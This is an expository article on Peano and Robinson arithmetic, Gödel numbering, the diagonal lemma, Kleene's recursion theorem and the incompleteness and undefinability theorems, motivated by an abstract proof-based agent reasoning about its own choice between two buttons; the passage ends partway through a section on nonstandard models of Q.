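# Peano Arithmetic and the axioms a logical agent needs to reason about itself

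## What are the axioms of Peano Arithmetic?

A proof-based agent is a program that chooses an action by searching for proofs about the results of its actions. A simple one might have two buttons and a formal description of its world. It runs through possible proofs one after another, looking for theorems of the form "if this program presses the left button, the payoff is 10". When the search ends, it presses the button with the highest payoff it has found a proof for. The description has to include the program itself, since what happens depends on which button the program presses. So some of the theorems it looks for are about its own behaviour, and it needs axioms that are strong enough to prove them.

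The usual starting point is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms of PA concern only adding one, addition and multiplication, but numbers can encode finite strings of symbols, including programs and proofs. An agent that reasons in PA can therefore reason about programs and proofs, including its own. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) notes that numbers can also encode other finite objects, such as graphs, so PA can serve as a foundation for finite mathematics as a whole.

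### Languages, proofs, theories and models

A first-order language is a set of symbols with rules for combining them. Every such language has variables, the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), the quantifiers ∀ (for every) and ∃ (there is), and the equals sign. The language of arithmetic adds the constant 0, the symbol S for successor (the next number), + and ×. "First-order" means that the variables range over individual objects, here numbers, and never over sets or properties of numbers. A sentence is a formula in which every variable has a quantifier, so that it makes a definite claim. For example, ∀x∃y (x = y + y) is the false claim that every number is even. The language has no digits, so 2 is written SS0, and logicians call such terms numerals. It also has no symbol for "less than", but x < y can abbreviate ∃z (Sz + x = y).

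*Provability Logic* (Church, 2019) defines a theory as a first-order language together with a set of sentences, the axioms. A formal proof is a finite sequence of formulas in which each line is an axiom, a law of logic, or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. The main rule is modus ponens, which infers B from A and A → B. The last line of a proof is a theorem. A program that can recognise the axioms can check proofs mechanically, so it can list all the theorems by checking every finite sequence of symbols in turn. A proof-based agent searches for proofs by running this procedure with a time limit.

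An interpretation of a theory picks a collection of objects and gives each of the theory's symbols a meaning in that collection. If all the theory's axioms are true under an interpretation, that interpretation is a model of the theory. The standard model of arithmetic consists of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with ordinary addition and multiplication. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 connects proofs, which work with symbols, to models. It establishes that a theory proves a sentence exactly when that sentence is true in every model of the theory.

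A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence. This is because ¬A → (A → B) is a logical truth for any B, so a theory that proves both A and ¬A also proves B, by applying modus ponens twice. An agent with inconsistent axioms could prove both that the left button pays 10 and that it pays nothing, and its choice would depend on which proof it found first.

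Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true of the standard numbers. (Logicians also call rules of proof sound if they never lead from truth to falsehood.) By the completeness theorem, a theory is consistent exactly when it has some model, whereas it is sound exactly when the standard numbers are one of its models. So every sound theory is consistent, but some consistent theories are not sound. *Formal Background for the Incompleteness and Undefinability Theorems* (Heck, 2022) gives an example. It starts with the basic rules for successor, addition and multiplication, and adds the sentence ∃x (x = Sx), meaning that some number is its own successor. This sentence is false of the standard numbers, but it is consistent with the basic rules, because they still hold if we add to the numbers a single object (Heck uses Augustus Caesar) that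 is its own successor. An agent with axioms like these would never contradict itself, but it could still act on a falsehood.

### The axioms, in symbols and in words

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀x (Sx ≠ 0) | Zero is not the successor of any number. |
| 2 | ∀x∀y (Sx = Sy → x = y) | Numbers with the same successor are the same number. |
| 3 | ∀x (x + 0 = x) | Adding zero changes nothing. |
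| 4 | ∀x∀y (x + Sy = S(x + y)) | Adding the successor of y gives one more than adding y. |
| 5 | ∀x (x × 0 = 0) | Multiplying by zero gives zero. |
| 6 | ∀x∀y (x × Sy = (x × y) + x) | Multiplying x by the successor of y gives x more than multiplying it by y. |
| 7 | ∀x (x ≠ 0 → ∃y (x = Sy)) | Every number except zero is a successor. |
| Induction | (A(0) ∧ ∀x (A(x) → A(Sx))) → ∀x A(x), for every formula A | If zero has a property, and the successor of any number with the property has it too, then every number has it. |

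Axioms 1 to 7 make up Robinson arithmetic (Q), which Raphael Robinson set out in 1950. PA consists of axioms 1 to 6 and induction. It doesn't need axiom 7 as an axiom because it can be proved by induction. Let A(x) be "x is zero or x is a successor". A(0) is true, and A(Sx) is true for any x, so by induction A(x) is true for every number.

The first two axioms stop the numbers from running in a circle. If SS0 were equal to S0, axiom 2 would give S0 = 0, which axiom 1 forbids; the same reasoning keeps any two different numerals apart. Axioms 3 and 4 are a recipe for addition. To work out 2 + 2, use axiom 4 twice and then axiom 3:

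SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) = SS(SS0 + 0) = SSSS0.

Axioms 5 and 6 do the same for multiplication, by reducing it to repeated addition.

### What induction does that calculation cannot

By axiom 3, x + 0 = x. A calculation proves the reversed equation, 0 + x = x, for any particular number. For example, 0 + SS0 = S(0 + S0) = SS(0 + 0) = SS0. This uses axiom 4 twice, and the calculation for a thousand uses it a thousand times. But each calculation covers only one number, and no finite number of them proves the equation for all numbers. Q can do every such calculation, yet it does not prove ∀x (0 + x = x).

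PA does. The proof, which Heck gives, takes A(x) to be the formula 0 + x = x.

1. A(0) is 0 + 0 = 0. This is axiom 3 with 0 in place of x.
2. Suppose A(x), that is, 0 + x = x. Taking successors of both sides gives S(0 + x) = Sx. By axiom 4, 0 + Sx = S(0 + x). Hence 0 + Sx = Sx, which is A(Sx).
3. Step 2 assumed nothing about x, so ∀x (A(x) → A(Sx)).
4. The induction axiom for this formula is (0 + 0 = 0 ∧ ∀x (0 + x = x → 0 + Sx = Sx)) → ∀x (0 + x = x). Steps 1 and 3 supply both halves of the "if" part, and modus ponens delivers ∀x (0 + x = x).

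A single short proof covers every number. Similarly, an agent can run a program only on the inputs it has time to try, but a proof can show what the program does on all inputs.

Induction also rules out a number that is its own successor. Zero differs from S0 by axiom 1, and if x differs from Sx then Sx differs from SSx by axiom 2, so PA proves ∀x (x ≠ Sx). The theorem 0 + x = x is the base case of an induction that proves x + y = y + x, and PA also proves the other familiar laws of arithmetic and the unique factorisation of numbers into primes. We only partly know what else PA can prove. In 2022 Heck wrote that PA is widely suspected to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but that this had not yet been shown.

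### Infinitely many axioms

The letter A in the induction schema is a placeholder for a formula, not a symbol of the language. The variables of the language range over numbers, so no sentence in it can begin "for every formula A". PA instead has infinitely many induction axioms, one for each formula, such as 0 + x = x or x ≠ Sx. A may contain other variables, as x + y = y + x does, and the axiom then holds for every value of y. A program can recognise each induction axiom by its form, so it can still check proofs.

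Ryll-Nardzewski (1952), in *The role of the axiom of induction in elementary arithmetic*, proved that no finite list of axioms can replace PA's infinite one. *Incompleteness of boundedly axiomatizable theories* (Enayat and Visser, 2023) states the theorem as saying that no consistent extension of PA in the same language has a finite list of axioms, so adding assumptions to PA does not help either. The restriction to the same language matters because some finite lists in a richer language, with variables for sets, prove exactly what PA proves about numbers. Any single proof uses only finitely many induction axioms, and an agent with a time limit uses only a finite part of PA, but by Ryll-Nardzewski's theorem no finite part is enough for every proof.

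### Dedekind, Peano and the second-order axiom

Richard Dedekind proposed axioms for the natural numbers in 1888, and Giuseppe Peano published a simplified version in 1889. Their induction principle was a single statement about sets: any set that contains 0, and contains the successor of each number it contains, contains every number. This is a second-order axiom because it quantifies over sets. It is strong enough to let one define addition and multiplication from successor alone. That is impossible in a first-order language, which is why PA has axioms 3 to 6.

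The first-order schema covers fewer sets than Dedekind's axiom. All formulas can be listed in an infinite sequence, but all sets of numbers cannot, so most sets have no formula that defines them and no induction axiom in PA. Dedekind's axiom applies to every set, and he used it to prove that any two models of his axioms have the same structure. The main step is to consider, in any model, the set K of objects that can be reached from 0 by finitely many steps of S. K contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by the axiom K contains every object in the model. Every model is therefore a copy of 0, S0, SS0 and so on.

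No system of mechanically checkable proofs captures everything that follows from Dedekind's second-order axioms. As Heck notes, the completeness theorem fails for second-order logic, at least when "every set" really means every set. A program that acts on proofs has to use some fixed set of rules, and any such rules allow the leftover objects that Dedekind excluded, so giving the agent the second-order axiom isn't enough.

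### Nonstandard numbers

We can see what these leftover objects are by adding a new constant c to the language and adding to PA the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > S0, c > SS0 and so on, one for each numeral. By the compactness theorem, a set of first-order sentences has a model whenever each of its finite parts has one. (If the whole set had no model, it would prove a contradiction. That proof would use only finitely many of the sentences, so those sentences would have no model either.) Any finite part of the enlarged theory contains only finitely many of the new axioms, so the standard numbers are a model of it if c stands for a large enough number. The whole theory therefore has a model, and in it c is larger than every standard number.

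This structure is a nonstandard model of PA, and c is a nonstandard number. PA proves that every number except zero has a predecessor, so the model contains c − 1, c − 2 and so on, all of them nonstandard, as well as c + 1, 2c and c × c. In order, the model begins with the standard numbers, followed by blocks that each look like the integers, endless in both directions, with another block between any two. Everything that PA proves is true in this model, so c is even or odd, for instance, and has a unique factorisation into primes. However, the American mathematician Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that no program can compute either the addition or the multiplication in a nonstandard model of PA whose elements one can list.

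Induction does not rule out c because no formula defines the set of standard numbers inside the model. That set contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so if a formula defined it, the induction axiom for that formula would imply that every element is standard, and c is not. Adding more true axioms would not help, because the construction uses only the fact that the axioms of PA are true of the standard numbers. It works equally well for the set of all true sentences of arithmetic.

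These nonstandard numbers matter to an agent that reasons about proofs, because once numbers encode proofs, "there is a proof of φ" becomes a claim that some number exists. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so some model of PA contains an element that satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of 0 = 1". That element is nonstandard and corresponds to no actual proof. But PA cannot prove that no such element exists, so an agent that believes only what PA proves cannot rule it out.

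### Kinds of formula, and a ladder of theories

How hard a sentence is to check depends on its quantifiers. A formula is bounded, or Δ0, if each of its quantifiers has a limit, as in ∀y < x or ∃y < x. An example is

∃y < x ∃z < x (y × z = x),

which holds when x is composite. For any given x, a finite amount of multiplying decides it.

A Σ1 sentence has the form "some number has property P", where P is Δ0, and a Π1 sentence has the form "every number has property P". Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is Π1, because checking any one even number takes only a bounded search for the two primes. Its negation, that some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes, is Σ1. If a Σ1 sentence is true, a search through the numbers will eventually find one with the property, and even Q can then prove the sentence by checking that number. A true Π1 sentence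 is not guaranteed to be provable in this way, because the search for a counterexample never ends. "This program halts and presses the left button" is Σ1, and so is "PA proves φ". The consistency of PA, the statement that no number encodes a PA proof of 0 = 1, is Π1.

A Σ2 formula has the form "there is an x such that for every y …" followed by a Δ0 formula, a Σ3 formula has one more alternation of quantifiers, and so on. Every formula of arithmetic is equivalent to one in some class Σn. Limiting the induction schema to formulas in one of these classes gives a theory between Q and PA in strength.

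| Theory | What it adds to the one before | A gain |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Axioms 1 to 7 | Every correct calculation, such as 2 + 2 = 4 |
| EA (elementary arithmetic) | Induction for Δ0 formulas, and an axiom that 2ˣ exists for every x | ∀x (0 + x = x) |
| IΣ1 | Induction for Σ1 formulas | For every x, a tower of x twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2 …) has a value |
| PA | Induction for all formulas | The Ackermann function, which outgrows every function that IΣ1 proves to have a value everywhere, has a value everywhere |

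The exponentiation axiom of EA says that xʸ exists for all x and y. The language has no symbol for powers, but *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) describes a bounded formula that expresses z = xʸ. Q with Δ0 induction proves the usual rules for that formula, x⁰ = 1 and x to the power Sy = xʸ × x, but does not prove that the power always exists. Heck's comparison of growth rates helps explain why. Every term built from S, + and × amounts to a polynomial, and 2ˣ eventually overtakes any polynomial, so no term can bound the quantifier in "there is a z equal to 2ˣ". Without a bound, that formula is Σ1, and Δ0 induction does not cover it. IΣ1 allows induction on such formulas. The power x⁰ exists, and if xʸ exists then so does xʸ × x, so by induction all powers exist. *Varieties of truth definitions* (2023) lists the exponentiation axiom among the theorems of IΣ1, which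 puts EA below IΣ1 on the ladder.

The functions that EA proves to have a value for every input are exactly the elementary functions, according to *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2025). These are roughly the functions that a program can compute in time bounded by a fixed-height tower of exponentials. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) describes EA as sufficient for almost all finitary mathematics outside logic and notes that, unlike PA, it has a finite list of axioms.

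*Fragments of arithmetic and cyclic proofs* (2025) records that the theories IΣ1, IΣ2, IΣ3 and so on become strictly stronger at each step and together make up PA. This gives a quick proof of Ryll-Nardzewski's theorem for PA itself, which says that no finite list of axioms has the same theorems as PA. If such a list existed, PA would prove its axioms from finitely many induction axioms, all of which would belong to some IΣn. Then IΣn would prove everything that PA proves, including theorems of IΣn+1 that IΣn cannot prove. Michael Rabin later sharpened the result. According to Enayat and Visser, he showed that neither PA nor any consistent extension of it in the same language can be axiomatized by a list of Σn sentences for one fixed n, even if the list is infinite.

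## How can a theory of numbers make statements about itself?

The language of arithmetic has no symbols for formulas, proofs or programs. Gödel got around this in 1931 by assigning a number to every formula and every proof. He then found arithmetical formulas that pick out the numbers of proofs, and built a sentence that refers to its own number. A proof-based agent needs the same construction to reason about itself.

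### Gödel numbers

A Gödel number is the number that encodes a formula, a proof or a program. Computers store text in a similar way. In ASCII, for example, 65 stands for the letter A. Heck replaces each symbol of arithmetic with a digit in base 16 (hexadecimal), where the letters a to f are the digits for 10 to 15.

| Symbol | ( | ) | ∃ | ∀ | ∨ | ∧ | → | ¬ | x | ′ | 0 | S | + | × | = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
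| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | a | b | c | d | e | f |

The prime symbol makes further variables x′, x″ and so on, so fifteen symbols are enough. The formula 0 = 0 becomes bfb, which in decimal is 11 × 256 + 15 × 16 + 11 = 3067.

Church uses powers of primes, as Gödel did. The code of the first symbol becomes the exponent of 2, the code of the second the exponent of 3, and so on. With the digits above, 0 = 0 would have the number 2¹¹ × 3¹⁵ × 5¹¹, about 1.4 × 10¹⁸. Factorising that number recovers the formula. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, considers this roundabout and prefers to read a formula directly as a numeral, as Heck does. The choice makes little difference as long as a program can convert formulas to numbers and back.

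Operations on formulas now correspond to operations on numbers. Putting ¬ in front of 0 = 0 gives 8bfb, which is 8 × 16³ + 3,067 = 35,835. In general, putting ¬ in front of a formula with k symbols adds 8 × 16ᵏ to its number. So the claim that one formula is the negation of another becomes a claim about their numbers.

### Storing a sequence in two numbers

That rule uses powers of 16, and the language has no symbol for powers. We could describe 16ᵏ as the last entry of a sequence that starts with 1 and in which each entry is 16 times the one before. But the variables of the language range over single numbers, so we first have to pack a sequence into numbers. Packing it in as digits or as exponents of primes would use powers again, which is circular. Gödel's β function avoids the circle, because it needs only addition, multiplication and remainders:

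β(c, d, i) = the remainder of c divided by 1 + (i + 1)d.

The numbers c and d together encode a sequence, and β(c, d, i) is its entry i, counting from 0. One example is c = 1521 and d = 6.

| i | Divisor, 1 + (i + 1) × 6 | Division | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1521 = 217 × 7 + 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 13 | 1521 = 117 × 13 + 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 1521 = 80 × 19 + 1 | 1 |

The pair (1521, 6) therefore stores the sequence 2, 0, 1.

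Every finite sequence can be stored in some pair. We can choose any d that is at least as large as every entry and is a multiple of every number from 1 up to the length of the sequence. In the example, 6 is a multiple of 1, 2 and 3. No two of the divisors then share a prime factor. Suppose a prime p divided both 1 + (i + 1)d and 1 + (j + 1)d, with i < j. It would also divide their difference, (j − i)d, so it would divide either d or j − i. But j − i is smaller than the length of the sequence, so it divides d, and p would divide d in either case. Dividing 1 + (i + 1)d by p would then leave remainder 1, which contradicts the assumption that p divides it.

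When no two divisors share a factor, the Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that, whatever remainders we choose, exactly one number c smaller than the product of the divisors leaves them. Here the product is 7 × 13 × 19 = 1729, so 1521 is the only number below 1729 that stores 2, 0, 1 with d = 6.

The claim that r = β(c, d, i) is easy to write in the language of arithmetic:

r < S(Si × d) ∧ ∃q < Sc (c = (q × S(Si × d)) + r).

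S(Si × d) is the divisor 1 + (i + 1)d, and q is the number of times it goes into c. The formula is bounded. We can express z = 16ᵏ by saying that there are numbers c and d such that β(c, d, 0) = 1, β(c, d, i + 1) = 16 × β(c, d, i) for every i < k, and β(c, d, k) = z.

The same method works for programs. When a program runs, its memory goes through a sequence of states, and a number can encode each state. "Program e halts on input x with output y" means that some numbers c and d store a sequence that begins with the starting state, follows the program's instructions at every step, and ends in a halting state with output y. Writing out "follows the instructions" in arithmetic is tedious but requires no new ideas. The result is a Σ1 formula because it has the form "there exist numbers with this checkable property."

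### What the theory proves about computations

An agent needs its theory to prove the results of computations as well as to express them. A formula Φ(x, y) represents a function f in a theory if, whenever f(n) = m, the theory proves

∀y (Φ(n, y) ↔ y = m),

with numerals in place of n and m. So the theory proves that m is the value of f at n and that nothing else is. This concerns only individual values. Q represents the function 2ˣ, for example, and so proves that 2⁵ is 32, but Heck points out that it does not prove that 2ˣ has a value for every x.

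Q represents every computable function, so PA does too. Oberhoff's proof starts with a few basic functions: the constant 0, adding one, picking out one of several inputs, testing whether two numbers are equal, addition and multiplication. It then builds new functions by feeding the outputs of some functions into another, or by searching for the smallest y such that g(x, y) = 0, where g is a function already built. These methods are enough to produce every function that a Turing machine can compute because, as Gödel noted in 1931, they can imitate a program that calls itself. The β function makes this possible by storing the intermediate results. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by a mechanical method.

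Q proves the values of the basic functions by calculation. For a search, the representing formula is "g(x, y) = 0, and g(x, z) ≠ 0 for every z < y". If the answer is 3, Q proves that g(x, 3) = 0 and that g(x, 0), g(x, 1) and g(x, 2) are not 0. It must also prove that nothing else satisfies the formula, including any nonstandard element of a model. It can do this because it proves that every number is smaller than 3, equal to 3 or larger than 3, and that the only numbers smaller than 3 are 0, 1 and 2. Those three fail because g is not 0 there, and any larger number fails because 3 is smaller than it and g(x, 3) = 0.

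Similar reasoning shows that Q can check any bounded sentence, which is why it proves every true Σ1 sentence. This property is known as Σ1-completeness. The argument, which Heck sketches, goes up through the kinds of sentence:

1. Q proves every true equation or inequality between particular numbers, such as 2 × 3 = 6 or 2 < 5, and refutes every false one (that is, it proves the negation).
2. It follows that Q proves or refutes every combination of these with ¬, ∧, ∨ and →.
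3. Q proves that ∀y < 3 A(y) is equivalent to A(0) ∧ A(1) ∧ A(2), and likewise for other bounds. So it proves or refutes every bounded sentence, and a true Σ1 sentence follows from a single such check.

If a program halts and presses the left button, PA proves that it does, but if the program runs forever, PA may or may not prove that it never presses the button.

### The proof formula and □

A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it needs a number too. Heck leaves the digit 0 free and uses it to separate the lines. The sequence with lines ∀x(x = x) and 0 = 0 has the hexadecimal number 4919f920bfb, about 5 trillion in decimal. In some systems of logic this sequence is a correct proof of 0 = 0.

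A program can check a proof and confirm that its last line is a given formula. Gödel had no computers, and Oberhoff notes that Gödel spelled out the procedure in a chain of 46 definitions.

An algorithm can check whether p encodes a PA proof of the formula that x encodes, so some formula, Proof(p, x), represents this check in PA. For any particular p and x, PA proves Proof(p, x) if it is true and ¬Proof(p, x) if it is false.

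Write ⌜φ⌝ for the numeral of the Gödel number of φ. For instance, ⌜0 = 0⌝ is a string of 3067 S's followed by 0. The provability predicate □ is then short for a formula of arithmetic:

□φ is ∃p Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝).

If PA proves φ, then □φ is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA also proves □φ. If PA does not prove φ, it still proves ¬Proof(0, ⌜φ⌝), ¬Proof(1, ⌜φ⌝) and so on, one number at a time. But ¬□φ is a claim about all numbers, and it does not follow from these separate theorems. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this by distinguishing weak from strong representation. A formula weakly represents a set if the theory proves it for exactly the set's members, and strongly represents the set if the theory also refutes it for every other number. □ represents the theorems of PA only weakly.

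### The diagonal lemma

A sentence cannot contain its own Gödel number as a numeral. The numeral for n has n copies of S in it, so any sentence that contains it has more than n symbols, and its Gödel number is far larger than n. What a sentence can contain is a description that happens to fit its own number. Church illustrates this with an English sentence in the style of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine:

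"when preceded by its quotation is unprovable" when preceded by its quotation is unprovable.

The sentence describes a procedure for putting a certain phrase's quotation in front of the phrase, and claims that the result is unprovable. Anyone who carries out the procedure ends up with the sentence itself, so the sentence refers to itself without using "I" or "this sentence".

Arithmetic uses the numeral ⌜φ⌝ in place of the quotation, and substitution in place of putting the quotation in front. If a is the Gödel number of a formula A(x), let subst(a, n) be the Gödel number of A(n), the formula with the numeral for n in place of x. For example, the formula x = 0 has the Gödel number 9fb in hexadecimal, or 2555 in decimal. Replacing x with the numeral for 2 gives SS0 = 0, whose number is ccbfb, or 838,651, so subst(2555, 2) = 838,651.

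We can substitute a formula's own number into it. For example, 2555 is the Gödel number of "x = 0", so subst(2555, 2555) is the Gödel number of the sentence "SS...S0 = 0", with 2555 S's. This sentence means that the Gödel number of "x = 0" is 0, which is false. Since subst is computable, some formula Sub(x, y, z) represents it.

The diagonal lemma states that for any formula F(x) whose only free variable (one without a quantifier) is x, there is a sentence G such that PA proves

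G ↔ F(⌜G⌝).

The proof in *The Diagonalization Lemma* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes four steps.

1. Let B(x) be the formula ∃y (F(y) ∧ Sub(x, x, y)). It means that if we substitute the number x into the formula that x encodes, the resulting formula has a Gödel number with property F.
2. Let k be the Gödel number of B(x), and let G be the sentence B(k), which is ∃y (F(y) ∧ Sub(k, k, y)).
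3. Substituting k into the formula with number k gives B(k), which is G. So subst(k, k) is the Gödel number of G. Because Sub represents subst, PA proves ∀y (Sub(k, k, y) ↔ y = ⌜G⌝).
4. PA can therefore replace Sub(k, k, y) in G with y = ⌜G⌝. It proves that G is equivalent to ∃y (F(y) ∧ y = ⌜G⌝), and hence to F(⌜G⌝).

G and F(⌜G⌝) are different strings of symbols, and the lemma shows only that they are provably equivalent. The construction is explicit enough to carry out on paper. The logician George Boolos told Heck that he once had a graduate student write out a formula for a very similar operation in the basic symbols, and that it took about six pages.

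Heck also states a more general lemma that handles several formulas at once and allows extra variables. Given F₁(x, y) and F₂(x, y), there are sentences G₁ and G₂ such that PA proves both G₁ ↔ F₁(⌜G₁⌝, ⌜G₂⌝) and G₂ ↔ F₂(⌜G₁⌝, ⌜G₂⌝). This is useful when two agents reason about each other.

### Programs that obtain their own code

In 1938, the American logician Stephen Kleene proved a counterpart of the diagonal lemma for programs. His recursion theorem states that for any program f with two inputs, there is a program e that does the same thing on every input x as f does on the inputs e and x. Here and below, one letter stands for both a program and its Gödel number. The theorem lets a programmer write a program as though it already had its own source code. Its proof uses the same trick as the proof of the diagonal lemma.

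1. For any two-input program p, let d(p) be the program "on input x, run p on the inputs p and x". It contains p twice, once as a program to run and once as data. Producing d(p) from p is simple text editing, so a program can do it.
2. Let q be the program "on inputs p and x, work out d(p), then run f on the inputs d(p) and x".
3. Let e be d(q). On input x, e runs q on the inputs q and x, so q runs f on the inputs d(q) and x. Since d(q) is e, this is f running on e and x.

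Here q corresponds to B(x), and e to G. If f outputs its first input, then e is a program that prints its own source code. Oberhoff derives the diagonal lemma by running a program on its own code. The program takes the code of a function and outputs the sentence "the value of this function at its own code has property F". When the program runs on its own code, the value in that sentence is the program's output, which is the sentence itself.

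We can now define the agent with two buttons. Let f be a program that takes a number e and writes down a description of a world in which program e chooses the button. It then runs the earlier proof search for theorems about what happens if program e presses each button, and acts on the result. This definition is not circular, because f treats e as an ordinary input. Kleene's theorem provides a particular program e that behaves exactly as f does on input e, so this e is an agent that searches for theorems about its own choice.

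Some agents in the theory are not programs at all, because what they do depends on whether a proof of any length exists. The diagonal lemma can define these directly. For example, there is a sentence L such that PA proves

L ↔ □(L → the payoff is 10).

If we read L as "the agent presses left", this describes an agent that presses left exactly when PA proves that pressing left would yield 10.

### Gödel's first incompleteness theorem

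Gödel applied the lemma to unprovability. His theorem, in a modern form, concerns any theory T that meets these conditions:

- A program can recognise the axioms of T.
- T proves the axioms of Q.
- T is 1-consistent, which means that it proves no false Σ1 sentence.

If a theory T meets the theorem's conditions, there is a sentence G that T neither proves nor refutes. PA meets them all, since its axioms are true of the standard numbers.

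Let □ stand for provability in T for the moment. The diagonal lemma, with "T does not prove x" as F(x), gives a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose T proves G. Then □G is a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves □G. But T also proves ¬□G, from G and the equivalence G ↔ ¬□G, so T is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including false Σ1 sentences. Since T proves no false Σ1 sentences, it does not prove G.

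Suppose instead that T proves ¬G. Then, by the equivalence, T proves □G. But we have just seen that T does not prove G, so □G is a false Σ1 sentence, and T proves no false Σ1 sentences.

So T leaves G undecided. G is also true, because it is equivalent to the claim that T does not prove it. G is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, the same kind of sentence as Goldbach's conjecture.

Showing that T does not prove G requires only that T is consistent, but showing that T does not prove ¬G requires a stronger assumption. If G is the sentence for PA, the theory PA + ¬G is consistent, since PA does not prove G. Yet PA + ¬G proves that some number encodes a PA proof of G, while also proving of each particular number that it does not. Gödel excluded such theories by assuming ω-consistency, which means that T never proves ∃x A(x) while also proving ¬A(0), ¬A(1) and so on for every numeral. The Stanford Encyclopedia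 of Philosophy explains that he needed this only for Σ1 formulas, a restricted condition called 1-consistency.

In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency alone is enough if one uses a different sentence. Oberhoff proves this with a program, which we can adapt to the two buttons. Let X be a program that goes through all the proofs in T, in order, until it finds a proof that X presses left or a proof that X does not press left. In the first case it presses right, and in the second it presses left. T proves the outcome of any computation that halts, so if X found either proof, T would prove both that X presses left and that it does not. If T is consistent, neither proof exists and X searches forever, so "X does not press left" is true, but T neither proves nor refutes it.

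Each of the conditions on T matters. If we take every true sentence of arithmetic as an axiom, we get a theory that is consistent, includes Q and leaves nothing undecided, but no program can recognise its axioms. The theory of addition without multiplication, which Mojżesz Presburger proved complete in 1929, does not include Q.

We can add G to T as an axiom, and the new theory then proves G trivially, so the theorem does not show that some truths are unprovable in every theory. The new theory still meets the theorem's conditions, at least if T is sound, so it has an undecided sentence of its own, and adding more axioms one after another never produces a complete theory.

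The diagonal lemma also shows that no program can decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it. If one could, some formula Thm(x) would strongly represent the theorems of PA. Let H be a sentence for which PA proves H ↔ ¬Thm(⌜H⌝). If PA proves H, it also proves Thm(⌜H⌝), and therefore ¬H. If PA does not prove H, it proves ¬Thm(⌜H⌝), and therefore H. Both cases are impossible if PA is consistent. An agent that has failed to find a proof therefore has no general method for telling whether a longer search would have succeeded.

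### Tarski's theorem

It is natural to ask whether a formula could pick out the true sentences, as □ picks out the provable ones. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski proved that none can. Suppose that True(x) held of exactly the Gödel numbers of the sentences that are true of the standard numbers. The diagonal lemma would then give a sentence λ such that

λ ↔ ¬True(⌜λ⌝).

PA proves this equivalence, so it is true. If λ is true, then True(⌜λ⌝) is false, so λ is not true. If λ is false, then True(⌜λ⌝) is true, so λ is true. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such formula exists.

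This is the same reasoning as in the liar paradox, "this sentence is false". English has a word for "false", so the sentence can be written in English. The argument proves that arithmetic has no formula with that meaning. Forbidding sentences from referring directly to themselves does not help. Heck describes a postcard with "The sentence on the other side of this card is false" on one side and "The sentence on the other side of this card is true" on the other. The general form of the diagonal lemma turns the two sides into a pair of arithmetical sentences, which lead to the same contradiction.

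Tarski's theorem gives another proof that PA is incomplete. A formula defines the set of sentences PA proves, and no formula defines the set of true ones, so the two sets are different. Since everything PA proves is true, there must be a true sentence that PA does not prove. This argument is shorter than Gödel's, but it does not produce an example of such a sentence.

The theorem also limits how an agent can express trust in its own proofs. The agent can't express "everything that PA proves is true" as a single sentence, because the language of arithmetic has no formula for "true". For each fixed n, the language does have a formula for truth restricted to Σn sentences, so the agent can express trust in PA's proofs of those sentences. It can also express trust one sentence at a time, using the reflection claim □φ → φ for each φ, but by Löb's theorem PA proves this claim only when it already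 proves φ.

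## Which axioms can be dropped before self-reference is lost?

Induction can be dropped entirely. Robinson arithmetic (Q) has seven axioms and no induction, but it represents every computable function. It can therefore prove the result of the one particular substitution that the diagonal lemma needs, so the lemma and the first incompleteness theorem both hold for Q.

Raphael Robinson arrived at those axioms in 1950 by examining the proof that PA represents every computable function. The proof uses induction only to show that every number except zero is a successor, so Robinson made that statement an axiom (axiom 7) and dropped the induction schema. nLab's *Robinson arithmetic* describes the result as in some sense a minimal set of axioms for Gödel's coding. According to *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015), the theory is called Q because the work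 that introduced it used P for Peano's theory, and Q is the next letter.

Q has finitely many axioms, so we can join them with ∧ into one sentence q. Q proves φ exactly when q → φ is a law of first-order logic, so a program that could decide which sentences are laws of first-order logic could also decide which sentences Q proves. No program can decide what Q proves, by the same argument as for PA, so no program can decide which sentences are laws of first-order logic. Alonzo Church proved this in 1936.

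### How little Q proves

In Heck's model with Augustus Caesar as an extra element, Caesar is his own successor. He is both even and odd, since he equals Caesar + Caesar and also the successor of that sum. But 0 + x = x and x + y = y + x still hold. We need two extra elements, a and b, each its own successor, to make these laws fail.

Axiom 4 gives x + a = x + Sa = S(x + a), so x + a must be its own successor. If a is the only extra element, x + a can only be a. If there are two, a and b, the axioms allow either value, so we can set x + a = b and x + b = a for every x. In these tables, the row labels give the left-hand term, and m and n are standard numbers.

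| + | n | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | m + n | b | a |
| a | a | b | a |
| b | b | b | a |

| × | 0 | n > 0 | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | m × n | a | b |
| a | 0 | b | b | b |
| b | 0 | a | a | a |

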